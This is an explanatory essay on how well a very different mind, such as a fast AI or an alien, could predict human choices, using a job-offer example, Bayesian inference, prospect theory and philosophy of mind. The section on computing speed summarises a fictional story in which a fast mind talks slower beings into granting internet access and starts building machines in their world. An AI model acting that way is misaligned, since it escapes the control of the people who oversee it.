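# Predicting Human Decisions from Outside: How Well a Very Different Mind Can Model People

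## What it means to predict a mind unlike your own

Predicting human decisions from outside means forecasting what people will choose without thinking the way they do or running a copy of their brains. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have each worked on parts of the problem. The predictor is the mind or system that makes the forecast, and the target is the one whose decision it forecasts. Usually both are human, and the predictor can ask what it would do in the target's place. Prediction is hard when that question gives the predictor a bad answer. Nobody has an alien mind to test, so the evidence comes from arguments, formal results, and measurements of how well non-human or unusual predictors do.

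### Four forecasts of one decision

An unemployed bookkeeper has a job offer at $24 an hour and must answer by Friday. She thinks that if she refuses, there is an even chance that a job at $30 will turn up soon afterwards. Otherwise she will settle for one at $20. Does she accept?

One predictor ignores what goes on in her head and looks for cases like hers in a file of past offers and what people did with them. This is a behavioural model, which maps situations to choices and leaves out the process in between. It needs data such as the survey behind Faberman, Mueller and colleagues (2016), *Job Search Behavior among the Employed and Non-Employed*, which covers people's current and previous jobs, how they searched, which offers they got and accepted, and the lowest wage they would take, which economists call the reservation wage. The reservation wage is especially useful. Alan Krueger and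 Andreas Mueller interviewed 6,025 unemployed workers weekly for up to 24 weeks in 2009 and 2010. According to their abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *More rooftop-ready results on reservation wages* (2011) reproduces, the wage people named predicted whether they took an offer, although many who wanted full-time work accepted part-time jobs that paid less. An ordinary laptop can do the computation, but the interviews are expensive.

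A second predictor attributes beliefs and desires to her and works out what a rational person with them would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. Suppose she wants money and is indifferent to risk. Refusing is then worth an average of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = $25 an hour, which is more than $24, so the predictor forecasts that she will refuse.

The trouble is finding out what she believes and wants. If the predictor cannot ask her, it has to work backwards from her behaviour. *AutoToM* (2025) sets out a common method, Bayesian inverse planning. The predictor lists candidate mental states, works out how an agent in each state would act, compares that with what the target did, and shifts its confidence towards the states that fit:

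P(mental state | actions) ∝ P(actions | mental state) × P(mental state)

Inferring a person's mental state may require only a record of her situation and her actions so far, but the computation can become unmanageable. *MindZero* (2026) points out that the list of possible mental states may be infinite and that each one needs its own round of forward planning. Behaviour also doesn't determine which mental state is the right one. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes even the narrower problem of recovering an agent's goals from its behaviour as underspecified, because several sets of goals fit the same actions.

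The rational agent may also be a poor model of the person. *An Empirical Analysis of Employed and Unemployed Job Search Behavior* used a fairly standard model of job search to estimate reservation wages, the lowest wages people would accept, for people in a 1980 survey. Most of them had accepted a job that paid less than the estimate.

A third predictor uses a model of the psychological process. Cumulative prospect theory is a well-known candidate, though it describes how people weigh outcomes and leaves out the order in which their thoughts occur. It allows for people treating gains and losses differently, and it replaces a probability p with a decision weight w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1−p)^γ). Fitting such a model requires giving many people the same problems, but with four parameters to fit, the computation is again small. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg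 and colleagues (2019) used 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries by 179 Zurich students, and estimated δ at 0.5 and γ at 0.525. With those numbers, an even chance gets a weight of one third. The value of money is almost linear in the same fit, so refusing is worth roughly 30/3 + 20 × 2/3 = $23.33 to the bookkeeper, and the forecast changes to acceptance. Weights estimated from students' valuations of lotteries may not carry over to job offers.

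The last predictor runs a model of her neurons and their connections, gives it the offer letter and sees how it responds. Nobody can do this. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that the human brain has 86 billion neurons and that the images needed to trace its wiring would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and reviewers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Mapping also destroys the tissue, so it is done after death, too late to predict whether she will take the job.

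Computing power looks like a smaller obstacle than mapping the wiring of a particular person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model with 86 billion simplified neurons that ran on 14,012 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so simulating a minute of brain activity would take one to two hours. But its builders estimated the wiring from brain scans in blocks three millimetres across, and the model doesn't reproduce any particular person's brain. The Allen Institute's *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that human brain emulation "might happen in our lifetime".

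### Predicting, explaining, and knowing what someone values

A predictor could correctly predict the bookkeeper's decision without knowing why she made it. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. They call such a model a simulation because it matches only outputs, and reserve "emulation" for a model that produces the same outputs through the same internal causes. By their definition, the neural-level simulation of the bookkeeper would count as an emulation.

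Explanations are especially useful when conditions change. If the government doubles unemployment benefits next week, records of past offers under the old rules may mislead, but an account of why people hold out for better pay can still help predict what they will do. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) similarly argues that a model that only predicts which countries will escape poverty is less useful than one that identifies the causes, because only the second helps anyone bring about development where it would not otherwise have happened.

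Accuracy also doesn't prove that an explanation is right, because a flexible enough formula can fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs accuracy with restrictiveness, which measures how badly a model fits randomly generated behaviour. A score of 0 means that the model can fit any pattern, and 1 means that it fits random patterns no better than a simple baseline does. The paper reports 0.28 for a popher version of prospect theory on two-outcome lotteries. So when prospect theory predicts behaviour well on those lotteries, that is fairly weak evidence that people weigh probabilities as the formula describes.

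A predictor can forecast a person's choice without knowing what the person values. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict choices from preferences, from inverse models, which infer needs and desires from choices. The behavioural model forecasts "accept" without either, so it cannot tell whether she likes the work or is frightened about the rent. A predictor can also get the mental state right and the behaviour wrong. In *SimpleToM* (2024), large language models read short stories and answered questions about what a character was aware of and what the character would do next. Even strong models that did well on the awareness questions did at least 30 percent worse on the behaviour questions. The newest models in that comparison, such as GPT-5, now have stronger successors, so the size of the drop may be out of date.

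### The four parts of the cognitive gap

The cognitive gap is the difference between predictor and target in how they decide, how fast they think, what they know and what they value. The $25 forecast shows the first difference on its own. The predictor has the bookkeeper's beliefs and wishes right, but its forecast is still wrong if she gives an even chance the weight of one third. The predictor would have a gap in knowledge if it hadn't heard that her father is ill and lives near the new office, and a gap in values if it had no idea why anyone minds a long commute.

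People can forecast what others will do by mental simulation, running their own decision process on the other person's situation. This works when the two minds are similar. The forecaster needs no theory of prospects or decision weights, because they distort the odds in much the same way as the person they are predicting. A very different mind can't use this shortcut. Neural-level simulation would avoid the problem by copying the target, so the remaining question is how well a predictor can do with the other three approaches.

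That question has three parts. The first is where theory of mind, the ability to predict or explain behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires, fails between minds that decide differently. The second is whether faster thinking makes up for a poor model of the other mind. There is reason to doubt it, because a predictor that repeats the sum above a million times before Friday gets $25 every time, but it could instead use that time to test a million rival accounts of the bookkeeper against her past behaviour. The third is what a partial value model, an incomplete account of what the target wants, can and cannot predict.

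### How to score a predictor

An accuracy of 75 percent means little by itself. If three quarters of job seekers accept the offers they get, a rule that always predicts "accept" is right 75 percent of the time without using any information about the individual. A predictor should therefore be compared with a baseline, a simple rule that it has to beat.

It also matters whether the forecast is about a person or a group. A predictor can be exactly right that three quarters of a group will accept an offer without being able to identify anyone who will. Fudenberg and colleagues studied how people play unfamiliar games with three possible moves. In one set of 359 games, the best forecast they could build from the payoffs alone got about 41 percent of individual moves wrong. An ideal forecast of the most common move in each game would have made no errors.

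*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) distinguishes a theory about one representative agent from a theory about a population whose members differ. The second kind must predict the spread of people's answers as well as the middle. Expected utility theory, the economist's standard account of rational choice under risk, failed this stricter test because it could not produce as much variation as the experimental subjects showed.

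How well a model appears to predict people also depends on how new the test is. Researchers normally fit a model on some of the data and score it on the rest, which may be fresh answers to the same problems or entirely new problems. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compared economic theories with general-purpose machine learning on how people value lotteries. When the test data came from the same pool of subjects, machine learning did slightly better for most pools. When the forecasts had to carry over to a new domain, the ranges of likely error overlapped, but those for machine learning were wider and reached substantially higher. Liang adds that the theories have the advantage specifically when the lotteries themselves are different. An outside predictor with extensive data on human behaviour should therefore be most cautious about decisions that are not in its data.

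### Irreducible error and completeness

Even a perfect model makes mistakes if it sees too little. Two bookkeepers with identical files may answer the same offer differently, and then no forecast from the file can be right about both. Irreducible error is the error that remains for the best possible model given the information available. Fudenberg and colleagues use it to define completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over the baseline that a model attains:

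completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − irreducible error)

Suppose the rule "everyone accepts" is wrong in 25 percent of cases, a model is wrong in 13 percent, and the best possible model with the same information would be wrong in 10 percent. The model's completeness is (25 − 13) / (25 − 10) = 12 / 15, or 80 percent, although it has removed less than half of the rule's total error. A better model could remove 3 of the remaining 13 percentage points, but removing the other 10 would require new information. Real completeness scores vary widely, from 10 percent for one model of how people fake coin flips to 95 percent for prospect theory on the Zurich lotteries.

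The irreducible error has to be estimated. Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table, which takes the average answer people gave for each lottery as the forecast for people outside the sample. This works because every lottery had nearly 180 answers. Job offers rarely repeat like that, and Liang explains that the usual substitute is the error of a flexible machine-learning model. If that model falls short of the best possible, the completeness score comes out too high. In the example above, a substitute error of 0.12 would raise completeness from 0.8 to 0.92.

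The completeness score also depends on the baseline. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted their subjects into three types, they printed a baseline error of 91.13 in one table and 104.17 in the next. They report 36 percent completeness for expected utility, which follows from the second figure. Using the first would give about 12 percent.

Irreducible error depends most of all on what the predictor can observe. In the coin-flip experiment, people wrote down eight flips that were meant to look random, and the task was to predict the eighth. With no information about the other flips, a predictor that always gives heads a probability of one half has a squared error of 0.25. Given the number of heads in the first seven flips, the best achievable error is about 0.2464, and given all seven in order, it is 0.2441. The gains are tiny because people are quite good at imitating a coin. The reduction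 was larger for the lotteries, where sorting people into types by their answers to five other lotteries lowered the best achievable error from 65.58 to 55.45, although this comparison is rough because the second figure comes from a smaller test set.

Suppose the predictor gains access to people's savings, and the irreducible error falls from 0.10 to 0.05. If a model ignores the new information, its completeness drops from 0.8 to 0.6, even though its forecasts stay the same. Similarly, a predictor that reads only the bookkeeper's offer letter and one that reads her synapses have different irreducible errors, so their completeness scores aren't directly comparable, although their raw errors on the same decisions are.

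## Philosophical arguments about prediction from outside

A predictor that could read the bookkeeper's synapses would have far more information than one that reads only her offer letter, but it might not need the extra information. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that a predictor can do well with very little information if it treats people as rational agents. Critics replied that people aren't rational enough for this to work, and that people can predict one another mainly because they are alike. If the critics are right, a predictor with a very different mind would have serious difficulty predicting people.

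### Three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how an opponent might predict a chess computer's next move. One way is to trace the electrical energy through the machine until it prints a move. This is the physical stance, which requires only the state of the object and the laws of nature. He thought it would work in principle but be hopelessly laborious in practice.

Someone taking the design stance ignores what an object is made of and assumes it will do what it was designed to do. Someone who has the chess program can predict its moves by following its instructions by hand. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. The prediction depends on the clock working as designed. If someone pumps it full of liquid helium, the predictor has to use physics instead.

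The bookkeeper's $25 forecast came from the intentional stance. Under Dennett's rules, the predictor first assumes that the target believes what it ought to believe, which is roughly every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The predictor then adds the desires the target ought to have, starting with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. False beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation.

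These forecasts are often coarse. They won't show exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, but they may justify confidence that he won't buy utilities today. They can also be uninformative. A lectern behaves just like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is, but attributing that desire to it adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew it would stay there.

### The Martian and the phone call

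The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a problem for this view. Suppose that Martians arrive who find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. They predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead by calculating the motion of every particle on Wall Street, without ever thinking of anyone as believing or wanting anything. Beliefs and desires would then seem to be only a convenience for observers who can't do the physics.

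Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers on the phone. But the market would have carried on in the same way if he had moved his fingers differently or another broker had placed the order. A Martian that doesn't see this has missed a pattern, even though all its predictions are correct. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* builds on this point, proposing that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unites events that otherwise have little in common. That would rule out attributing beliefs and desires to thermostats, which Dennett was willing to do.

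He then imagines a contest. A Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs. Gardner answer the phone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop on the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same thing but has to calculate much more. For example, it has to calculate that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles from the house and avoid hitting another vehicle, whose path it has worked out over hundreds of metres.

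The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how anyone could know that the person who got out to buy the wine would get back in. Even if the Martian calculated in advance what the Earthling was going to predict, it would still be baffled that someone with so little information got it right.

Dennett admits that the story has a flaw. A Martian that enters a contest with an Earthling already treats the Earthling as a being with beliefs and a wish to win. Dennett concludes that intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and those they communicate with, although they might fail to apply it to us.

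The Martian predicts at least as accurately as the Earthling without using the intentional stance, and would be more accurate if the car were going to crash. The contest therefore doesn't show that an outside predictor needs the stance to be accurate. The stance lets a predictor use less information and computation, and makes it easier to work out what would have happened otherwise. If the driver had gone to a different wine shop, the Earthling's forecast would still hold, but the Martian would have to redo its calculation.

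The Earthling also knows local customs, an advantage that Dennett doesn't dwell on. No one could work out from rationality alone that people serve wine when the boss comes to dinner, or that shops put bottles in paper bags. An alien that took the intentional stance on its first day on Earth wouldn't know these things, so it would probably make a much vaguer forecast from the same phone call.

### People who make mistakes

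Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprint of a 1981 essay, objects that the intentional stance describes ideal agents and that people aren't ideal. Suppose an astronaut sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. He might have got the sum wrong by hand because the computer was down, or seen an asteroid through the window but forgotten to allow for its gravity. Both explanations are ordinary, but neither can be true of an ideally rational agent, which believes everything that follows from its beliefs. People's desires also fall short of the ideal. A man who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives may stare at the bar for a minute and then buy it.

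Dennett dealt with this objection in several places, including a direct reply, *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). Stich finds two answers in Dennett's earlier writings, a hard line and a soft line. The hard line is that when a prediction fails, people first look for something the target didn't know or a goal they had overlooked, and question the target's rationality only as a last resort. Stich replies with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives two cents too little change. People first assume that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, rather than that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or is a cheat.

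The soft line is to start with an ideal agent and add people's actual failings as needed. In *True Believers*, Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances require. He accepts that nobody is perfectly rational or has a perfect memory. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, he thinks there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have, in which case even a cleverer interpreter could not discover them.

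Stich prefers the soft line, which is clearly better for prediction. But the predictor then needs to know how a person departs from the single rational ideal, and the ideal is little help in guessing which of the huge number of possible departures applies. An alien might lower its estimate of the bookkeeper's rationality and still have no reason to suspect that she gives an even chance a weight of one third.

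Stich's own account of how people predict one another has worse implications for an alien. He thinks people measure others against themselves rather than against an ideal standard. He compares two workers. Oscar, a safety engineer, failed to stop a dangerous operation because the warning sign followed from his data only through a theorem that nobody had yet proved. Otto had memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashed, but when he saw the light he did nothing, because evacuating never occurred to him. Both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what they knew. Oscar has a good excuse, but people hearing Otto's story look for a hidden motive because they can't imagine making his mistake themselves.

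There are presumably also mistakes that an alien can't imagine making. If it never forgets an object it can see, it may treat the astronaut as people treat Otto, and conclude that he wanted to crash. It would then expect more sabotage from him, when he will actually be especially careful about asteroids from now on.

### Using one's own mind as the model

Philosophers disagree about how people make allowances for each other's failings so easily. According to the theory-theory, people rely on general knowledge about minds, most of which they couldn't put into words. The central principle of this knowledge is that beliefs and desires cause actions. To predict what the bookkeeper will do, a person works out what she believes and wants, then applies general rules about how beliefs and desires produce choices.

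Simulation theory, which Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman introduced in the 1980s, replaces most rules about how people think and act with mental simulation. To predict whether a woman will accept a job offer, the predictor runs their own decision process on her situation without acting on the outcome. Goldman thinks the predictor then introspects on the imagined decision and attributes it to her. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, thinks this introspection is unnecessary. Heal applies simulation mainly to reasoning, where the predictor only needs to share the other person's basic abilities as a thinker. Imagining that one has taken a drug, by contrast, is a poor way to find out what it does.

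The process can also run backwards, from an action to the goal behind it. The brain could do this with a theory of planning or with its own planning system. Gordon favours the second, and points to experiments in which watching someone else's movement interferes with one's own, especially when the movement has a visible goal. This suggests that watching and moving compete for the same neural resources. The experiments support his view only modestly, because using the same resources to watch and make arm movements doesn't show that people use their own decision process to predict whether someone will take a job.

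His main argument is that a theory of minds takes effort to acquire, store and apply, and a brain that has to deal with other brains like itself can avoid most of that effort by using itself as a stand-in. He compares this to video compression. Very little changes between two frames a thirtieth of a second apart, so it is efficient to copy the old frame and encode only the differences. People likewise start by assuming that everyone faces the same facts. If a woman steps to one side, an observer explains it by the puddle in the path. The observer needs to think about her beliefs only if something doesn't fit, such as when she walks straight into the water.

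Simulation saves work only if the corrections are small. An alien simulating a person might have to change nearly everything, just as copying the last frame of a film doesn't help when the film cuts to a new scene. A missing fact, such as the illness of the bookkeeper's father, is easy to add once someone mentions it. A predictor with different senses would have more trouble modeling what she notices, because it would start from a different set of facts. Her preferences and emotional reactions are harder still, because a predictor that has never disliked commuting has no such feeling of its own to adjust.

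The worst errors come from the decision process itself, and better inputs don't fix them. An alien that treats a 50% chance as 50% will still turn down the $24 job when it imagines the bookkeeper's choice. It could get the right answer by pretending that the chance of a better offer is one in three. But to choose that number, it needs a rule about how people distort probabilities, so it is relying on a theory and no longer gains anything by simulating.

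### Whose reasons would an alien attribute?

An alien that can't use its own mind as a model of people's minds has to work out their beliefs and desires from the outside. In the extreme case, which philosophers call radical interpretation, the interpreter starts out knowing nothing about the target's language or state of mind. The best-known accounts, by Donald Davidson and David Lewis, both depend on a principle of charity, under which the interpreter should assume that the target is largely reasonable.

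Davidson's version sets requirements that any target's mind has to meet. For example, the target's beliefs must be logically consistent, and the target and the interpreter must agree about which observations support which conclusions (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2026, *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*). Davidson showed that if minds meet such requirements, an interpreter could in principle discover someone's mind by observing and communicating with them. He didn't claim that people actually do it this way.

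Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could settle what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. His principle of charity is roughly that the interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires the interpreter would have had with Karl's history. Lewis also thought that platitudes about the mind determine what words like "belief" mean. One platitude is that a person who has heard something from someone knows it. Apperly and colleagues point out that this is false when the speaker was joking or the listener wasn't paying attention.

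One of two problems raised for Davidson's account is that it requires a potentially infinite number of observations. In a standard psychological test, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. Most people over the age of four or five expect him to look in the blue cupboard. But Maxi might think the chocolate is in the blue cupboard every day except Thursdays. A short record of his behaviour can't rule this out, so people rule it out by making background assumptions that they don't notice.

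The other problem is irrationality. If Maxi prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, an interpreter who insists on consistency has to decide which preference is a mistake. Dismissing any one of the three would make the other two consistent, so the interpreter can't choose on grounds of rationality. People tend to make the same choice as others around them would.

An alien would have to settle such questions too, and charity would lead it towards its own answers. Logical consistency may be the same for everyone, but judgements about what counts as good evidence, or what is worth wanting, depend on the interpreter. One of Stich's examples is a man who collects spiders, although they are worth nothing and he doesn't find them pretty. He dislikes hot weather, but he spends his vacation in the Nevada desert looking for a species he lacks. An alien with no concept of a hobby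 might charitably decide that he wants the spider for food. It would then correctly predict that he will go to the desert, but wrongly expect him to eat the spider if he catches one.

Talking to people would correct many such errors. Dennett says that nobody could attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelet and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy without hearing the person order it. More evidence also helps. Dennett cites the computer scientist John McCarthy, who compared the problem to codebreaking, where a longer coded text makes it less likely that two unrelated decipherings both fit. Dennett accepts that two different interpretations of a person could work equally well, but thinks this hardly matters in practice.

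He may be too optimistic about predictors that aren't human, because a formal proof shows that a predictor can't determine what someone wants from behaviour alone without also knowing how that person falls short of rationality. An alien interpreting us charitably would therefore probably start by attributing its own reasons to us and replace them wherever they led to wrong forecasts. Where its reasons and ours led to the same forecasts, it wouldn't discover its mistake until a situation arose in which the forecasts differed.

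### Agreement that people learn

Apperly and colleagues think the problems with Davidson's account show that skill at reading minds takes more than identifying mental states accurately. In their view, a good mindreader comes up with interpretations that other people, including the person being interpreted, would accept as plausible and appropriate.

On their account, a person first uses rules to exclude most possibilities. Anna Karenina, for example, lives in nineteenth-century Russia and can't have opinions about smartphones. A few candidates then come to mind, and the person picks the most suitable one. Years of talking and doing things with others determine which candidates come to mind and which seems best. They call this asynchronous coordination, because people coordinate beforehand and can draw on it later when alone.

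Choosing a present takes the same skill. In their example, a secretary called Bruno buys opera tickets for his head of department. He is confident she would like a wine-tasting class even more, but some of her colleagues don't drink, and drawing attention to her taste for alcohol could be awkward. A prediction of Bruno's choice based only on which present she would enjoy most would be wrong.

Some of their evidence comes from a study in which adults interpreted a picture of a man with his daughter. Without any context, 60 percent thought he was focused on what she was saying. Among those who first read that he had invited her out to tell her he was divorcing her mother, 80 percent thought he was worried about the news he had to give. Younger and older adults also tended to prefer different interpretations. Each condition had only 20 people, and the results show that interpretations vary with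 context and age, but not that past coordination is the reason. In another study, of 2,612 people, participants understood a story better when they resembled its author, although the resemblance mattered least for the best mindreaders.

An alien would have no such history with people. How much this matters depends on its goal. Agreement is a sensible standard for someone who has to live among other people, but a predictor is right or wrong according to what the target does. The bookkeeper's friends could all agree about why she left her last job and all be wrong about whether she will take the next one. The alien would lack a quick way to reach sensible guesses, so it would have to test and reject explanations that no human would think of, like the one about Thursdays.

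A more general reason to expect trouble is that the effects of a belief or goal depend on everything else in the mind that holds it. When the bookkeeper says that she wants something steady, another person knows without being told that she would probably give up some pay for it, that she wouldn't accept a prison sentence on the same grounds, and that she may feel differently once her savings recover. They know because the same wish would have much the same effects in them. An alien could learn these effects one at a time as patterns in her behaviour, but it would have little idea which patterns would continue after a major change in her life.

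### What intelligent species might share

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, was more hopeful. He argued in the 1980s that intelligent species would share basic concepts because they all have limited space, time and materials, and so need ways to represent objects, causes and goals. He also expected them to arrive at the same simple ideas, such as arithmetic, because the alternatives that serve the same purpose are far more complicated.

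Dennett reached a similar conclusion by imagining a visit to a distant planet whose inhabitants are as unlike human beings as possible. If natural selection produced them, they must respond to at least some common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. A visitor can find out what threatens them and what they need, work out which goals and information would serve those needs, and start predicting what they will do. The visitor needs only the ideas of rationality, perception and action, and doesn't have to assume that the inhabitants eat, sleep or run. Their senses might work by radar. Dennett adds that they would share our belief in logical truths and wouldn't normally want to destroy themselves.

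The argument works just as well with an alien visiting Earth. It could see that people need food and shelter, that they get these with money, and that $30 an hour is therefore better than $24. It would also have the concept of a belief, since according to Dennett any beings that observe, theorise and communicate must see themselves as having beliefs and desires. Human institutions would help it too. If the bookkeeper wants the job and the offer lapses on Friday, she will almost certainly answer by then, however her mind works.

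Stich objects that natural selection rewards useful beliefs, which needn't be true or rational. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to avoid all similar-looking food, even if most of it is harmless. He also doubts that anyone can say what a creature ought to believe. When a frog flicks its tongue at a fly, should it believe that there is an insect there, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue will be followed by something tasty?

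The first point matters more for prediction. An alien can infer from shared constraints which problems people have to solve, but a problem like avoiding poison has several workable solutions. A species with a better memory might remember exactly which berries made it ill and keep eating the rest. An alien from that species could correctly infer that people want to avoid poison and still be surprised when someone who once got sick from an oyster refuses all shellfish for twenty years.

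## What computing speed can and cannot supply

If an alien thought a million times faster than people do, it could consider a huge number of explanations for why a diner refused an oyster before the waiter took the plate away. Whether it chose the right one would depend on how much it could learn from the same evidence by thinking more.

### What a faster thinker gains

Rational Animations' *That Alien Message* (2024) presents a well-known fictional case for speed. It is an animated version of a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence. In the story, stars start to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that encodes a picture. People are cleverer on average than they are today, and they have ten years to study each picture before the next one arrives. From the first few, they work out much of the physics of the senders' five-dimensional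 universe. The senders are not very bright, and three of their days last half a billion years on Earth, so people live about 60 billion times faster. In that time people learn how the senders think, talk them into providing internet access and start building tiny machines in their world. The humans represent a fast artificial mind, and the senders represent us.

Yudkowsky argues that people learn far less from their observations than they could. On average, a yes-or-no observation can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, and people rarely come close to that. Suppose a predictor starts with a billion equally likely accounts of how the bookkeeper makes decisions. If each of her answers rules out half of the remaining accounts, 30 answers leave about one. A predictor that rules out only a quarter each time needs 73. Better thinking could therefore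 cut the number of questions by more than half, but it couldn't bring the average much below 30.

He also claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame. He doesn't claim that it would prefer general relativity to Newton's theory, and on that evidence it shouldn't, because the two theories predict the same fall to any precision a webcam could measure and Newton's is simpler. More thinking would add general relativity to the theories it considers, but three frames couldn't show that general relativity was right.

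People are also harder to predict than falling apples. Yudkowsky relies on the laws of physics being fairly simple, but the bookkeeper's decision may depend on her father's illness and on what her last manager was like. Even in the story, people get only some of what they know about the senders' minds from the pictures. They also make guesses based on how such creatures might have evolved, and then they talk to the senders.

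Speed also lets a predictor look further ahead. If the bookkeeper asks for $26, the employer may refuse, agree or offer a shorter week, and she will then respond. With ten plausible replies at each step, five steps give 100,000 possible conversations, which a fast machine could easily check. But if the predictor has an 80 percent chance of getting each reply right, it has about a one in three chance of getting all five right. Chess engines choose much better moves when they search deeper, but the best move isn't always the one a person will play.

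Finally, a fast enough machine could run a detailed model of a person before the person acts. On Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, a machine about 120 times faster than the one behind the largest brain simulation would keep up with a brain, and a faster one would get ahead of it. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, imagines such a simulation telling people their decisions before they make them, which he thinks they would find demoralising. But extra speed wouldn't reveal how the bookkeeper's neurons are connected or that her sister is going to phone on Thursday. Without knowing about the call, the simulation might reach the wrong answer even with a perfect copy of her brain.

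### When more thinking changes nothing

The bookkeeper usually prefers a sure thing to a gamble, and a predictor has two explanations for this. Either she gives even chances too little weight, or she can't afford to lose because she has no savings. All her recorded choices date from when she had no savings, and under both explanations she had an 80 percent chance of taking the sure thing each time. Then she inherits $50,000 and receives the offer of $24 an hour. Her chance of accepting is still 80 percent under the odds explanation, but only 30 percent under the savings explanation.

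Bayes' rule shows how much the record should affect the predictor's confidence in each explanation:

new odds = old odds × P(choice | odds explanation) / P(choice | savings explanation)

Each sure thing she took multiplied the odds by 0.8 / 0.8, and each gamble multiplied them by 0.2 / 0.2. Both ratios equal 1, so if the predictor gave the two explanations equal probability at the start, it still does after a thousand choices. Its forecast for the new offer is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or a 55 percent chance that she accepts, and more computing time would not change it.

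Her actual decision would help immediately. If she accepts, the probability of the odds explanation rises to 73 percent (a ratio of 8 to 3). If she refuses, it falls to 22 percent.

Thinking can still help if the predictor has overlooked evidence it already has. It might realise that the two explanations imply different things about the insurance she bought last year, or that one of them fits badly with what it knows about other people. If there is no such evidence, it has to wait for her to do something new.

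### Waiting for people to act

Data can separate two explanations that disagree even slightly about the recorded choices. Suppose one explanation gave a probability of 0.7 to each choice a person made, and the other gave 0.6. Each choice multiplies the odds in favor of the first explanation by 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.17. If the odds start even, they are about 22 to 1 after 20 choices and about 102 to 1 after 30.

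Real data would probably be less kind, because the better explanation wouldn't do better every time. Say that one explanation gives her a 70 percent chance of taking the sure thing and the other gives her 60 percent, and that she actually takes it 70 percent of the time. Whenever she gambles, the evidence favours the wrong explanation. Ten choices, seven of them for the sure thing, change the odds by a factor of

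(0.7 / 0.6)⁷ × (0.3 / 0.4)³ ≈ 1.24

At that rate, it takes about 213 choices to reach odds of 100 to 1, which is about four years if she makes one such choice a week. At that pace, the odds would have reached only about 1.7 to 1 over the 24 weeks of Krueger and Mueller's interviews.

A predictor that thinks a million times faster would still have to wait those four years, because experiments on people run at human pace. It could save time by watching 213 people for a week instead, but this would mostly teach it what people have in common, so it would still need to watch the bookkeeper herself if she is unusual. Some effects also take a long time to appear, such as how six months without work changes what she will settle for.

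The predictor could use its speed to find better questions. If it finds questions where a particular answer has a 90 percent chance under one explanation and a 10 percent chance under the other, two such answers would bring the odds to 81 to 1 in favor of the first explanation. They could replace years of watching her make less informative choices. In the inheritance example, the predictor could ask what she would do if she had $50,000 in the bank, though she might not know and might guess wrong.

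### Does predicting a decision take as long as making it?

So far the problem has been a lack of evidence. Some results in computer science seem to imply that prediction would be slow even with complete information. In one of them, the time hierarchy theorem, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in 1965 that, roughly, computers can solve more problems if they have more time.

Lloyd, who works on quantum computing at MIT, applies the proof to decisions. He treats anyone who makes a decision as a program that reads a description of a problem and answers yes or no by a deadline, with silence counting as no. Every program has a number. Suppose someone had a method that could predict any program's answer to any problem within the same deadline. They could then build a contrarian program that takes a number, uses the method to predict what the program with that number would answer if given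 its own number, and gives the opposite answer. The contrarian program also meets the deadline, so it has a number of its own. Given that number, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. This is impossible, so the method can't exist. Any method that works for every program must sometimes take longer than the program itself.

The result is stronger when there is no deadline. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every other program, whether that program will ever finish. From this, Lloyd concludes that no general method can tell whether someone will ever reach a decision.

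These results don't show that the bookkeeper's decision is hard to predict. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) describes Lloyd's imagined predictor as a single function that has to be right about all deciders on all inputs. A predictor of people only has to handle people, and it can sometimes be wrong. The rule that the bookkeeper accepts any offer above her reservation wage takes a moment to apply, even if she agonises until Friday. This rule could be right 95 percent of the time without contradicting the theorem.

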